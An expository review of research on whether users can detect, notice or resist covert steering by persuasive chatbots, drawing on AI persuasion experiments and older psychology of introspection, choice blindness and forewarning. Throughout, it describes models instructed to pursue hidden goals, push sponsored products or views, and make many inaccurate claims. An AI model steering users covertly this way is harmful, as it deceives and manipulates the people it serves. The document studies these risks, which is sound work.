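# Whether users, including trained experts, can detect influence from a persuasive AI in long interactions

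## What counts as detecting an AI's influence

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini answer messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text and then adjust to behave in particular ways. People ask these systems for facts, advice and help with purchases, and the answers can change what they believe or choose, which is often why they ask. But whoever controls a system can also instruct it to push users towards a policy, candidate or product, and researchers who have given models such instructions find that users' opinions and choices shift. Whether users can detect this influence and whether noticing it would protect them are separate empirical questions.

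### Four questions

The phrase "detecting AI influence" covers at least four abilities, and evidence about one of them often passes for evidence about another.

Researchers have done a good deal of work on whether people can tell that a text came from an AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, found that interrogators could tell model-written answers from human ones more often than chance, by margins that differed markedly between generations of models. This skill matters on social media, where a bot may pose as a voter. It is of little use to people who open a chatbot on purpose, because they already know they are talking to an AI and can't learn from that what instructions the operator has given it.

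A separate question is whether the AI is steering the conversation, which means pushing the user towards a particular belief or choice, openly or covertly. Detecting steering means correctly telling steered conversations from unsteered ones. A user who can do this has what consumer researchers call persuasion knowledge, an understanding that someone is trying to persuade them, and how.

Awareness of influence means knowing that one's own belief or choice has changed and what changed it. Awareness and detection can each occur without the other. A shopper may recognise a sales pitch but wrongly believe that it had no effect. Another may know that they changed their mind but attribute the change to their own reflection.

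Resistance, finally, means shifting less under an influence attempt, whether or not one noticed it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, over three rounds of messages. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their political party. This warning reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28% compared with a neutral message, so most of the effect remained. Because ChatGPT was correcting an error, the people who resisted it ended up less accurate, so resistance doesn't always reflect good judgment.

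The same measure can also have quite different effects on noticing influence and resisting it. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a warning and "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled how accurately people identified the promoted books but did not significantly change how many people chose one.

### Persuasion and manipulation

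Persuasion, in the broad sense that suits most of the experiments, is changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) quotes a textbook definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which also requires that the persuader intend the effect and that the other person keep some freedom. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness in judgment, instead of offering reasons.

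Writers disagree about how persuasion and manipulation are related. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, treats them as mutually exclusive, because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject while manipulation deceives them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the harmful subset of persuasion. This difference in wording matters little. The harder problem is that some cases are borderline under any definition.

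The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation and so describes it as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that this wording makes patients more likely to agree. The statement is true, and the patient can work out the fatality rate from it, but the surgeon chose the wording for an effect that has nothing to do with the reasons for operating. According to the entry, having to choose one wording or the other does not excuse this, just as the unavoidable bumping on a crowded train does not excuse a deliberate shove. A chatbot with a hidden goal and a strict instruction not to lie is in the surgeon's position at every turn, because it chooses which true things to mention and in what order. Akbulut and colleagues tested nearly this arrangement in one condition,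 where the model had a covert goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive.

What counts as detecting manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. In an influential account, the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition nearly settles whether people can detect manipulation, because any influence they easily notice does not qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious to their targets, yet people still call them manipulation. This seems a good reason not to make hiddenness a necessary condition, and instead to test by experiment how hidden a given tactic is.

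Muir and colleagues asked 164 people in the UK to rate influence techniques from a list of 42 for how covert, harmful and effective each was and how much choice it left. They had predicted that people would see persuasive techniques as open and manipulative ones as covert. Instead, participants rated manipulative and coercive techniques as harmful and obvious, and persuasive ones as mild and covert. This makes sense, since a threat is easier to recognise as influence than friendliness is. The participants were judging descriptions of techniques, so the ratings show what people expect to notice. If those expectations are correct, users who watch for pressure will notice crude attempts at influence but miss pleasant ones.

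### Influence that no participant can see

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

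Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the control group's average opinion estimates what the treated participants would have thought, on average, without the conversation. No such estimate exists for a single person. Let Y(1) be a person's opinion after talking to the AI, and Y(0) the opinion they would have held at the same moment without it. The AI's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two can be observed. Comparing the person's opinions before and after the conversation gives the change, which can differ from the effect. If a participant moves from 40 to 52, the AI may account for all 12 points, or answering the questions may have set them thinking and they would have reached 50 anyway. A participant who stays at 40 may also have been influenced, if they would otherwise have drifted down to 33.

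An experiment can establish that a chatbot influenced a group of people, but even an attentive member of the group cannot observe what they would have thought or done without it. Users can only infer its influence from indirect evidence, such as a slanted choice of facts. Even good evidence of this kind may be a poor guide to the size of the effect. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change, so a user who noticed every cue would still not know how much they had been influenced.

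The choice of control group also affects what a study measures. In the DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control participants read one-sided information cards, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to slanted information. The two groups could differ little even if both were influenced. The comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, captures the whole effect of a persuasive conversation.

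### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Detection of steering is easier to measure because the experimenter knows which conversations contained it. The measurement needs both a hit rate, which is the share of steered conversations that users call steered, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of unsteered conversations that they call steered. The hit rate alone doesn't show whether users can tell the two kinds of conversation apart, because a user who calls every conversation steered has a hit rate of 100%.

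Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists have used since the 1960s, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes an observer who receives some amount of evidence on each occasion and says "yes" whenever it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the typical evidence on signal occasions and on noise occasions, in units of the evidence's spread, so a d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of occasion apart. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is separate from sensitivity. A more suspicious person has a lower threshold, which produces both more hits and more false alarms.

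Training and warnings can easily make people more suspicious without making them better at detection, and hit rates alone can't distinguish the two. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), researchers trained analysts to spot AI-generated images using 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, which might simply have taught them to answer "AI" more often. But signal-detection analysis showed that the analysts had become better at telling the two kinds of image apart, with d′ rising by 0.36 and no significant shift in the criterion.

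In an invented example of steering, users flag 22% of steered chats and 15% of unsteered ones. The 22% is close to the 22.3% of participants who reported any bias when the shopping chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' study actively pushed sponsored books. The 15% is made up because every condition in that study promoted some products, so none provides a clean false-alarm rate. These rates give d′ = z(0.22) − z(0.15) = −0.77 + 1.04, or about 0.26. With equal numbers of steered and unsteered chats and the best possible threshold, someone with that sensitivity would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

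Suppose also that 5% of all chats are steered. Of 2,000 chats, 100 are steered, and the user flags 22 of them. The user also flags 285 of the 1,900 chats that are not steered. Of the 307 flagged chats, 22 are steered, or about 7%. The table compares this user with two other invented ones.

| User | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Alarms that are right if 5% of chats are steered | Alarms that are right if 50% are |
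|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 15% | 0.26 | 7% | 59% |
| Suspicious | 55% | 45% | 0.25 | 6% | 55% |
| Reliable | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 51% | 95% |

The suspicious user catches more than twice as much steering as the ordinary user but is no better at distinguishing steered chats from unsteered ones. When 5% of chats are steered, unsteered chats outnumber steered ones by 19 to 1, so the reliable user's hit rate must be at least 19 times the false-alarm rate for even half the alarms to be right. Saying that users can reliably detect steering therefore implies a d′ somewhere above 2.5, about ten times the ordinary user's, which is a far stronger claim than saying that they do better than chance.

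The true proportion of steered chats is unknown and depends heavily on what counts as steering. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of people's real ChatGPT conversations, classed 18.3% of turns as successful steering by the system and another 24.6% as failed attempts. Those figures include ordinary suggestions, such as those a helpful assistant offers at the end of an answer. Alarms would be right more often under such a broad definition, but users would learn little from them. Covert steering on behalf of a third party is presumably much rarer, and the rarer it is, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

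### How large a shift there is to notice

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also show how large an influence users would need to notice. Reading a 200-word persuasive message written by a model moved opinion by 6 to 7 points on the 100-point scale, and conversation with the same models was 41% to 52% more persuasive. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. A nine-point shift can take someone from mildly opposing a policy to mildly supporting it, but it could still pass for an ordinary change of mood.

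A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. In one set of conversations, detailed in the supplement to the published version, the chat moved people by 8.8 points at first, and 3.2 points of that remained a month later. The static message moved people by 6.1 points, of which 3.0 remained, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. Someone trying to notice either influence weeks later would be looking for a shift of about three points.

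Of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the participant's own moral values did worse than the bare instruction. But in the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and an automated fact-check, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A user who listens for flattery or pressure would find little to object to. To detect the steering, the user would have to judge which facts the model presents and whether they are true, which requires already knowing the subject or checking.

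### What "long" can mean

These interactions were short by everyday standards. Participants could take between 2 and 10 turns with the model, and they averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes. The studies by Akbulut and colleagues required at least five turns, and DiGiuseppe and Robison used three. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* compares single messages with conversations of several turns, so a second reply is enough to put a conversation in the longer category. Most research on AI persuasion uses one short chat of this kind.

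Long interaction can also mean repeated sessions with the same system, or weeks and months of use, during which a person may come to rely on an assistant for many unrelated things. Few experiments last that long, although one field experiment ran for eight weeks. The month-long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues does not count as long interaction, because it measured how much of the effect of a single session remained.

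More time could help either the user or the persuader. More conversations give the user more evidence. If each chat gave an independent clue with a d′ of 0.26, and the user pooled the clues perfectly, sensitivity would grow with the square root of the number of chats, reaching 2.6 after a hundred, the level of the reliable user in the table. But this would require the user to remember everything and know what an unsteered chat would have looked like. Someone who has used only one assistant, with the same slant throughout, has no unsteered chats for comparison. And if their opinions drift slowly along with the conversations, their sense of what counts as slanted drifts too.

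## How well people know what changed their minds

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists ran experiments in which they asked people whether something had influenced them, and many of the answers were wrong. The psychologists could check the answers because they controlled the influence and could measure its effect on a whole group. Asking people is also the most obvious way to find out whether a chatbot influenced them.

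### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which 52 passers-by examined a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

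Nisbett and Wilson argue that people know what they think but cannot observe how they came to think it. When asked why, people look for a plausible cause and report that. The weave of a stocking, for example, seems a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Because this feels like looking inward, people don't realise they are guessing.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea with a file on a woman applying for a counselling job. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants read the file, rated the applicant, and said how much each detail had affected each rating. A second group guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings, without seeing the file. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the true effects at 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement,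 but the guesses correlated at 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the guessers did about as badly. Even the readers' accurate reports could therefore have come from common knowledge about what makes a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

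These correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares averages across only five details. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) criticised the statistical tests, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong.

People also report being influenced by things that had no effect, errors known in signal detection as false alarms. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. In another study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean–moon" raised the rate at which people later gave related answers, such as "Tide" when asked for a detergent,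 from 10% to 20%. When asked about the pairs, about a third of participants said they had probably had an effect. This is weak evidence of partial awareness, because for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, more than twice as many people reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

If this theory is right, answers to "did the AI influence you?" will mostly reflect what people already believe about AI. Whatever the chatbot did, users who think of it as a kind of encyclopaedia will say no, and users who have read alarming articles about AI persuasion will say yes. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the true cause is conspicuous and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. A heavy-handed sales pitch meets these conditions, but the order in which a fluent adviser presents the options does not. Nor does the adviser's failure to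 mention a drawback, because people rarely cite something that didn't happen as a reason.

### Forgetting the old opinion

People can't know that an adviser changed their mind unless they notice that it changed. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson recount, George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) surveyed high-school students on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they formed groups of three students who agreed about busing and added a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it.

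The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. A control group remembered its answers accurately. The students who had originally favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

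Of the older experiments, this one is closest to a conversation with a persuasive AI. It suggests that users can't reliably tell how much their attitudes have shifted by comparing what they think now with what they remember thinking. A note of their views written before the conversation would show the change, but not its cause.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals instead of groups. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

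Participants pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to 26% at most when it includes those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, with as much confidence, detail and emotion as when they explained their real choices. In some explanations they cited features that only the wrong face had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness.

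People often fail to correct political answers that have been secretly reversed. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, stopped people in two Swedish cities before the 2010 election and asked how far they agreed with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While 113 of them filled in the form, the experimenter secretly filled in another and stuck it over the original. The new form reversed enough answers to make the overall result favour the opposing coalition. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they were asked to explain, usually saying that they had misread the question. Those who called themselves politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more than the others.

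The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that placed them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions moved 15.9 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points towards the true total in a control group. Hall and colleagues say that 48% were willing to consider changing sides, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from one coalition to the other.

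The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried a similar trick in Buenos Aires shortly before a bitterly fought presidential election. Participants noticed 40% of the changes, and none of those who had backed either candidate changed their vote. In an online version, people left 55% of 4,848 altered answers uncorrected, and they changed their voting intentions about as rarely as a control group did. Many of these voters missed changes to their answers but still did not switch to the candidate the altered answers favored. Some told the researchers that strong feelings ruled out voting for the other party.

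False answers can also alter memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who hadn't noticed that a false answer had replaced their own later misremembered their original answer in the direction of the false one 68% of the time. They misremembered unaltered answers only 19% of the time.

Swapping the photograph in someone's hand is a card trick, not persuasion, and a chatbot can't do it. But a chatbot can summarise a user's preferences inaccurately and base advice on the summary. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested a similar situation by asking 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then showing them the rejected one as their choice. They objected to 9% of the swaps.

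### Noticing without objecting

All these rates depend on participants reporting the swaps they notice, and some may stay silent out of politeness, indifference or reluctance to accuse a researcher of cheating. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this possibility with 64 people by measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments, pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported them. Many participants also identified unreported swaps once the researchers had told them about the trick. The study concludes that people usually detect the change but hesitate to report it.

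The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A widening pupil shows that a person registered something, but not that they consciously knew what it was. Rieznik and colleagues found a similar sign in their online experiment, where people were less confident in altered answers even when they accepted them. Wu's results are harder to interpret. Nine participants described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end but hadn't objected to any of it. They may have noticed at the time and kept quiet, or worked it out only when asked.

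A doubt that never leads anyone to object or check may offer little protection against a persuasive adviser. The adviser's apparent competence also seems to matter. In three experiments, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. A fluent chatbot that rarely makes obvious mistakes appears reliable, so its users would probably be more likely to blame themselves when something seems wrong.

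### Guided introspection

Nisbett and Wilson left open the possibility that people could sometimes observe their own thinking, and they mentioned that their studies had not tried coaching people in introspection. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) tried it in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* by repeating the experiment with faces. Each participant again met three swaps. After two of them, the experimenter handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons in the usual way. After the third, the experimenter handed it over face down and began an "elicitation interview", in which a trained interviewer helps someone relive a particular moment.

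The interviewer asks what the person was seeing, hearing and feeling when the choice began, and then how it unfolded. Whenever the person starts giving general explanations or justifications, the interviewer brings them back to the moment of the choice. Participants detected 80% of the swaps with this help, but did about as badly as the people in the original experiment without it.

This is a large improvement, and it shows that the memory of a choice can survive even when people don't normally use it. But skill at introspection may not explain all of the improvement. In the unguided rounds, participants looked at the wrong face while they explained themselves, which could have overwritten their memory of the right one. In the guided rounds, the wrong face was out of sight, and they spent the interview rehearsing their memory of the right one. Participants were also recalling their own choice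 and the experience of making it, so a user who relived a chatbot conversation in this way might remember which argument won them over, and perhaps that they had leaned the other way before, but not why the chatbot selected that argument. The user would also need a trained interviewer, or the discipline to do the same alone before the memory fades.

### "Other people, perhaps, but not me"

People readily accept that influence and bias are common, but they tend to make an exception for themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) found that people who read descriptions of a series of biases rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. In a later sample of more than 600 US residents, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found that over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more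 biased.

Pronin attributes this to an introspection illusion, in which people treat what they find by looking inward as good evidence of why they think as they do. They judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Because biases mostly work unconsciously, they find nothing and conclude that they are unbiased. Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) recorded people thinking aloud about whether bias had affected their answers, then played the recordings to others. The speakers concluded that they were probably unbiased, but the recordings did not convince the listeners. A user who searched their thoughts for an AI's influence would find the reasons it gave them, which would feel like ordinary reasons for holding an opinion.

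The sociologist W. Phillips Davison (1983) described a related pattern, the third-person effect, in which people expect mass media messages to affect others more than themselves. Doctors tend to think this way about drug marketing. This gap alone does not show which estimate is wrong, because people might be right about themselves and overestimate the effect on others. To test this, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2008) gave students conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana to read and compared their attitudes with those of students who had not read them. The readers accurately estimated how much the material had changed their classmates' attitudes but underestimated how much it had changed their own. As in the busing experiment, they misjudged what they had thought before.

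Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that neither cognitive ability nor a disposition to think carefully reduced people's blind spots, and that more able people tended to have slightly larger ones. People who saw themselves as less biased were no better at avoiding the biases. An intelligent user's confidence that a chatbot has not swayed them is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't.

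### Were the questions fair?

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argue that many findings that people are unaware of what influenced their decisions depend on poor measurement. They say that to test awareness fairly, researchers should ask promptly about the information that actually drove the decision, using questions sensitive enough to pick up whatever the person knows. One of their examples is a gambling task in which players learn to avoid decks of cards that lose money over time. Early researchers concluded that players began choosing the better decks before they knew which ones were better. But when Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked more detailed questions, most players who chose well could also say which decks were better.

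Newell and Shanks make a similar objection to the stocking experiment. Shoppers probably examine a row from left to right, compare each pair with the best so far, and prefer the new one if it seems at least as good. When the pairs are identical, this favours the last one. If so, a shopper who says "that pair seemed the best" has described the decision correctly, because position affected only the order of the comparisons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with its psychological causes. Mouratidou's *Choice awareness and manipulation blindness* proposes renaming choice blindness, arguing that people miss the swap but are not blind to their own choices.

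The objection is a good one and weakens the broad claim that people have no idea how they decide, but it is much less reassuring for someone talking to a persuasive AI. Suppose a user opposes a new railway after reading three facts about its cost, and the operator told the chatbot to leave out the benefits. When asked why, the user answers "because of the cost". That answer is accurate, and the user understands their own reasoning very well. But they don't know why they had those three facts to reason from, and they can't find out by introspection.

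If Newell and Shanks are right, users will often be able to identify the argument that moved them, especially if someone asks them specific questions straight after the conversation. Their argument gives no reason to expect users to recognise the AI's hidden goal.

### Epistemic vigilance

People would have less need to know what changed their minds if they were good at rejecting bad information. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue on evolutionary grounds that people are fairly good at this. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people still rely on communication, they must have ways of filtering it. According to the paper, listeners compare a claim with what they already believe and assess the arguments for it, and they also judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

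Hugo Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, uses this theory to argue that people are less gullible than most people think. Propaganda, advertising and political campaigns usually change few minds, and they work best on people who already partly agree. For instance, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. The Argentine voters fit this pattern too.

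People could filter claims well without being able to explain how, so Mercier can be right about resistance to persuasion and Nisbett and Wilson right about people's limited awareness of what influences them. But the two views suggest different levels of concern. If the filter works, people who can't say what influenced them will still mostly have changed their minds for decent reasons.

Conversational AI is a hard test of people's ability to filter out bad claims. The shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured are much larger than the minimal effects of election campaigns, although much of the difference may come from the setting, since their participants gave the model their full attention and answered questions immediately afterwards. The success of models that supplied plenty of facts is consistent with vigilance theory, which holds that people are open to good arguments. The finding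 that the most persuasive models were also unusually inaccurate is harder to reconcile with the theory. People can catch implausible claims by comparing them with what they already believe, but this doesn't help them catch a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar subject.

Listeners have even less evidence for judging the speaker. People judge a salesperson partly by what the salesperson stands to gain. A chatbot earns no visible commission, and its fluency and breadth of knowledge suggest competence, so a vigilant listener has reason to trust it. The theory can explain why DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning of political bias made the model less persuasive, since the warning gave listeners a motive to consider. It also predicts that, without such a warning, users will resist a fluent adviser with a hidden goal when it contradicts something they know or care strongly about, but will resist rather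 little when they came for help because they didn't know the answer.

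## Whether knowing about a bias prevents its effects

Warnings, disclosure labels and training courses rest on the idea that people who know about an influence can guard against it. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1960s with speeches, adverts, flattery and random numbers, and their results range from strong protection to none.

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994), in *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They argue that people can undo an unwanted influence on a judgment only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and can control their response enough to adjust it. For example, to give a fair mark to a pupil she likes, a teacher has to suspect that her liking has raised the mark, want to correct it, know how many points it added, and be able to put the liking aside. If any of these is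 missing, the mark will probably still be wrong. Their survey of earlier experiments, which Econlib (2010) quotes, fits this account. Making people aware of a bias removed it in some experiments and left it unchanged in others, and in the rest people corrected too little or too much.

### Awareness

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just considered. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) gave students a high ID number, asked whether it was larger or smaller than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then asked how many doctors the book listed. The ID number raised the students' estimates even though it was unrelated to the number of doctors.

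In the largest of these experiments, with 408 students, seven groups were also warned that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and were asked not to let this happen. Some of the warnings explained that large numbers raise estimates, and some mentioned the ID number specifically. One warning came only after the students had answered, and they could then revise their answers. Every warned group still gave higher estimates than a control group that had not seen a number, and none differed significantly from the group that saw the number without a warning.

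The warnings persuaded students that anchoring affects people in general, but not that it had affected them. On average, they said the number had almost no effect on their own answers and slightly more effect on other people's. Yet those who reported no effect on themselves gave an average estimate of 365 doctors, compared with 219 in the control group. This is another example of the bias blind spot, and it means the warnings failed to give students the awareness of their own bias that Wilson and Brekke's account requires.

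In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Brad Sagarin and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish adverts that cite a real authority from adverts that use a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. The lesson made the fake authorities less persuasive and the real ones more persuasive, and a second experiment found that the effect lasted beyond the day of the lesson and appeared outside the laboratory. In a third experiment, some students were told that everyone is vulnerable to such adverts. Others first rated an advert with a fake expert, and the lesson then pointed out that if they had found it at all convincing, it had fooled them. This demonstration produced the strongest resistance, while the general statement added little. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites an earlier argument that people may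 not recognise their own fallibility until they are personally confronted with it. Chatbot users rarely get such a demonstration, because nobody tells them afterwards which answers the operator had slanted.

People can also become aware of an influence by recognising the tactic behind it, a process Marian Friestad and Peter Wright (1994) describe in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Over their lives, people learn how advertisers and salespeople try to persuade them, and they combine this with what they know about the subject and the particular persuader. When a customer realises that a remark is a sales tactic, its meaning changes. For example, they now take a compliment on a jacket as an attempt to sell it. Friestad and Wright do not assume that the customer will then resist. Customers have their own goals, and this one may still buy the jacket because they need one and the tactic seems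 harmless.

Spotting a tactic also takes attention. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) found this in experiments about shop assistants who flattered customers. People in the customer's role, who were busy with the purchase, were less likely than observers to suspect an ulterior motive, unless the motive was obvious. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is in much the same position as the customer, with a task to finish and little sign of an ulterior motive.

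Inoculation prepares people to recognise a persuasive attack before they meet it. William McGuire developed the method in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He chose beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, and gave some participants weak arguments against them along with rebuttals. This protected the beliefs against a later, stronger attack better than reading arguments in their favour did. In McGuire's account, the weak attack makes people realise that their belief is vulnerable and gives them practice in defending it. Newer versions prepare people for common tactics instead of attacks on particular beliefs. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players play someone who produces misinformation. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, the game led people to rate tweets that used common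 misinformation techniques as less reliable.

People can learn to recognise a manipulative tactic without getting better at judging whether a claim is true. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 people, who read true and false news headlines with and without emotionally manipulative wording. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the manipulative wording, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy. Even then, it worked by increasing belief in true headlines. This makes sense because both true and false headlines can be written with or without emotional wording.

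Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite more favourable evidence on inoculation, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that it improved people's discernment without making them more distrustful in general. The disagreement may come partly from the test materials. Pennycook and colleagues object that earlier studies used invented messages that made no claim to truth. With such messages, participants may only need to spot the tactic. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, rather than better at telling true headlines from false ones.

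### Motivation

Wanting to be accurate does not by itself remove a bias. Wilson and colleagues offered some students a restaurant dinner for the most accurate estimate of the number of doctors, but the prize did not reduce anchoring on an ID number they had seen. Students competing for the prize on this question believed that the ID number had affected them less than it affected others, while students whose prize depended on a different question believed it had affected them more. Only 22 students saw the number, but this comparison tentatively suggests that trying harder can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

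People may not try to correct some influences because they are pleasant. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) asked 41 people to work with a computer that commented on their performance. One group received neutral comments, another received praise they believed was sincere, and a third received praise they knew was unrelated to how well they were doing. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes the task as a simple guessing game and says the researchers told the third group explicitly and repeatedly that the praise was meaningless. The third group still felt better than the group with neutral comments, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses resembled those of people who believed the praise.

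This study is small, with about 14 people in each group, and its main results concern feelings and opinions, not whether anyone followed the computer's advice. There is nothing mistaken about enjoying an empty compliment, but these participants had all the information they needed to avoid taking it as evidence that they had performed better. They were probably not looking for a bias to correct, since nothing depended on their ratings.

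Forewarnings of persuasion have a better record, apparently because they give people a reason to resist. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, combined experiments that warned people, at most 15 minutes in advance, of a message opposing their views. In 14 of 17 comparisons, people who received the message after a warning were less persuaded than people who received it without one, and in 12 the difference was at least a third of the standard deviation of people's attitudes. William Benoit's 1998 meta-analysis of 12 studies also found that warnings reduced persuasion.

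This protection was usually partial. Wood and Quinn's data set includes seven comparisons between warned people and people who received no message. In five of them, the warned people's attitudes were still closer to the message, although the difference was not always statistically significant. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about ChatGPT left most of the persuasive effect in place, which is consistent with these older results.

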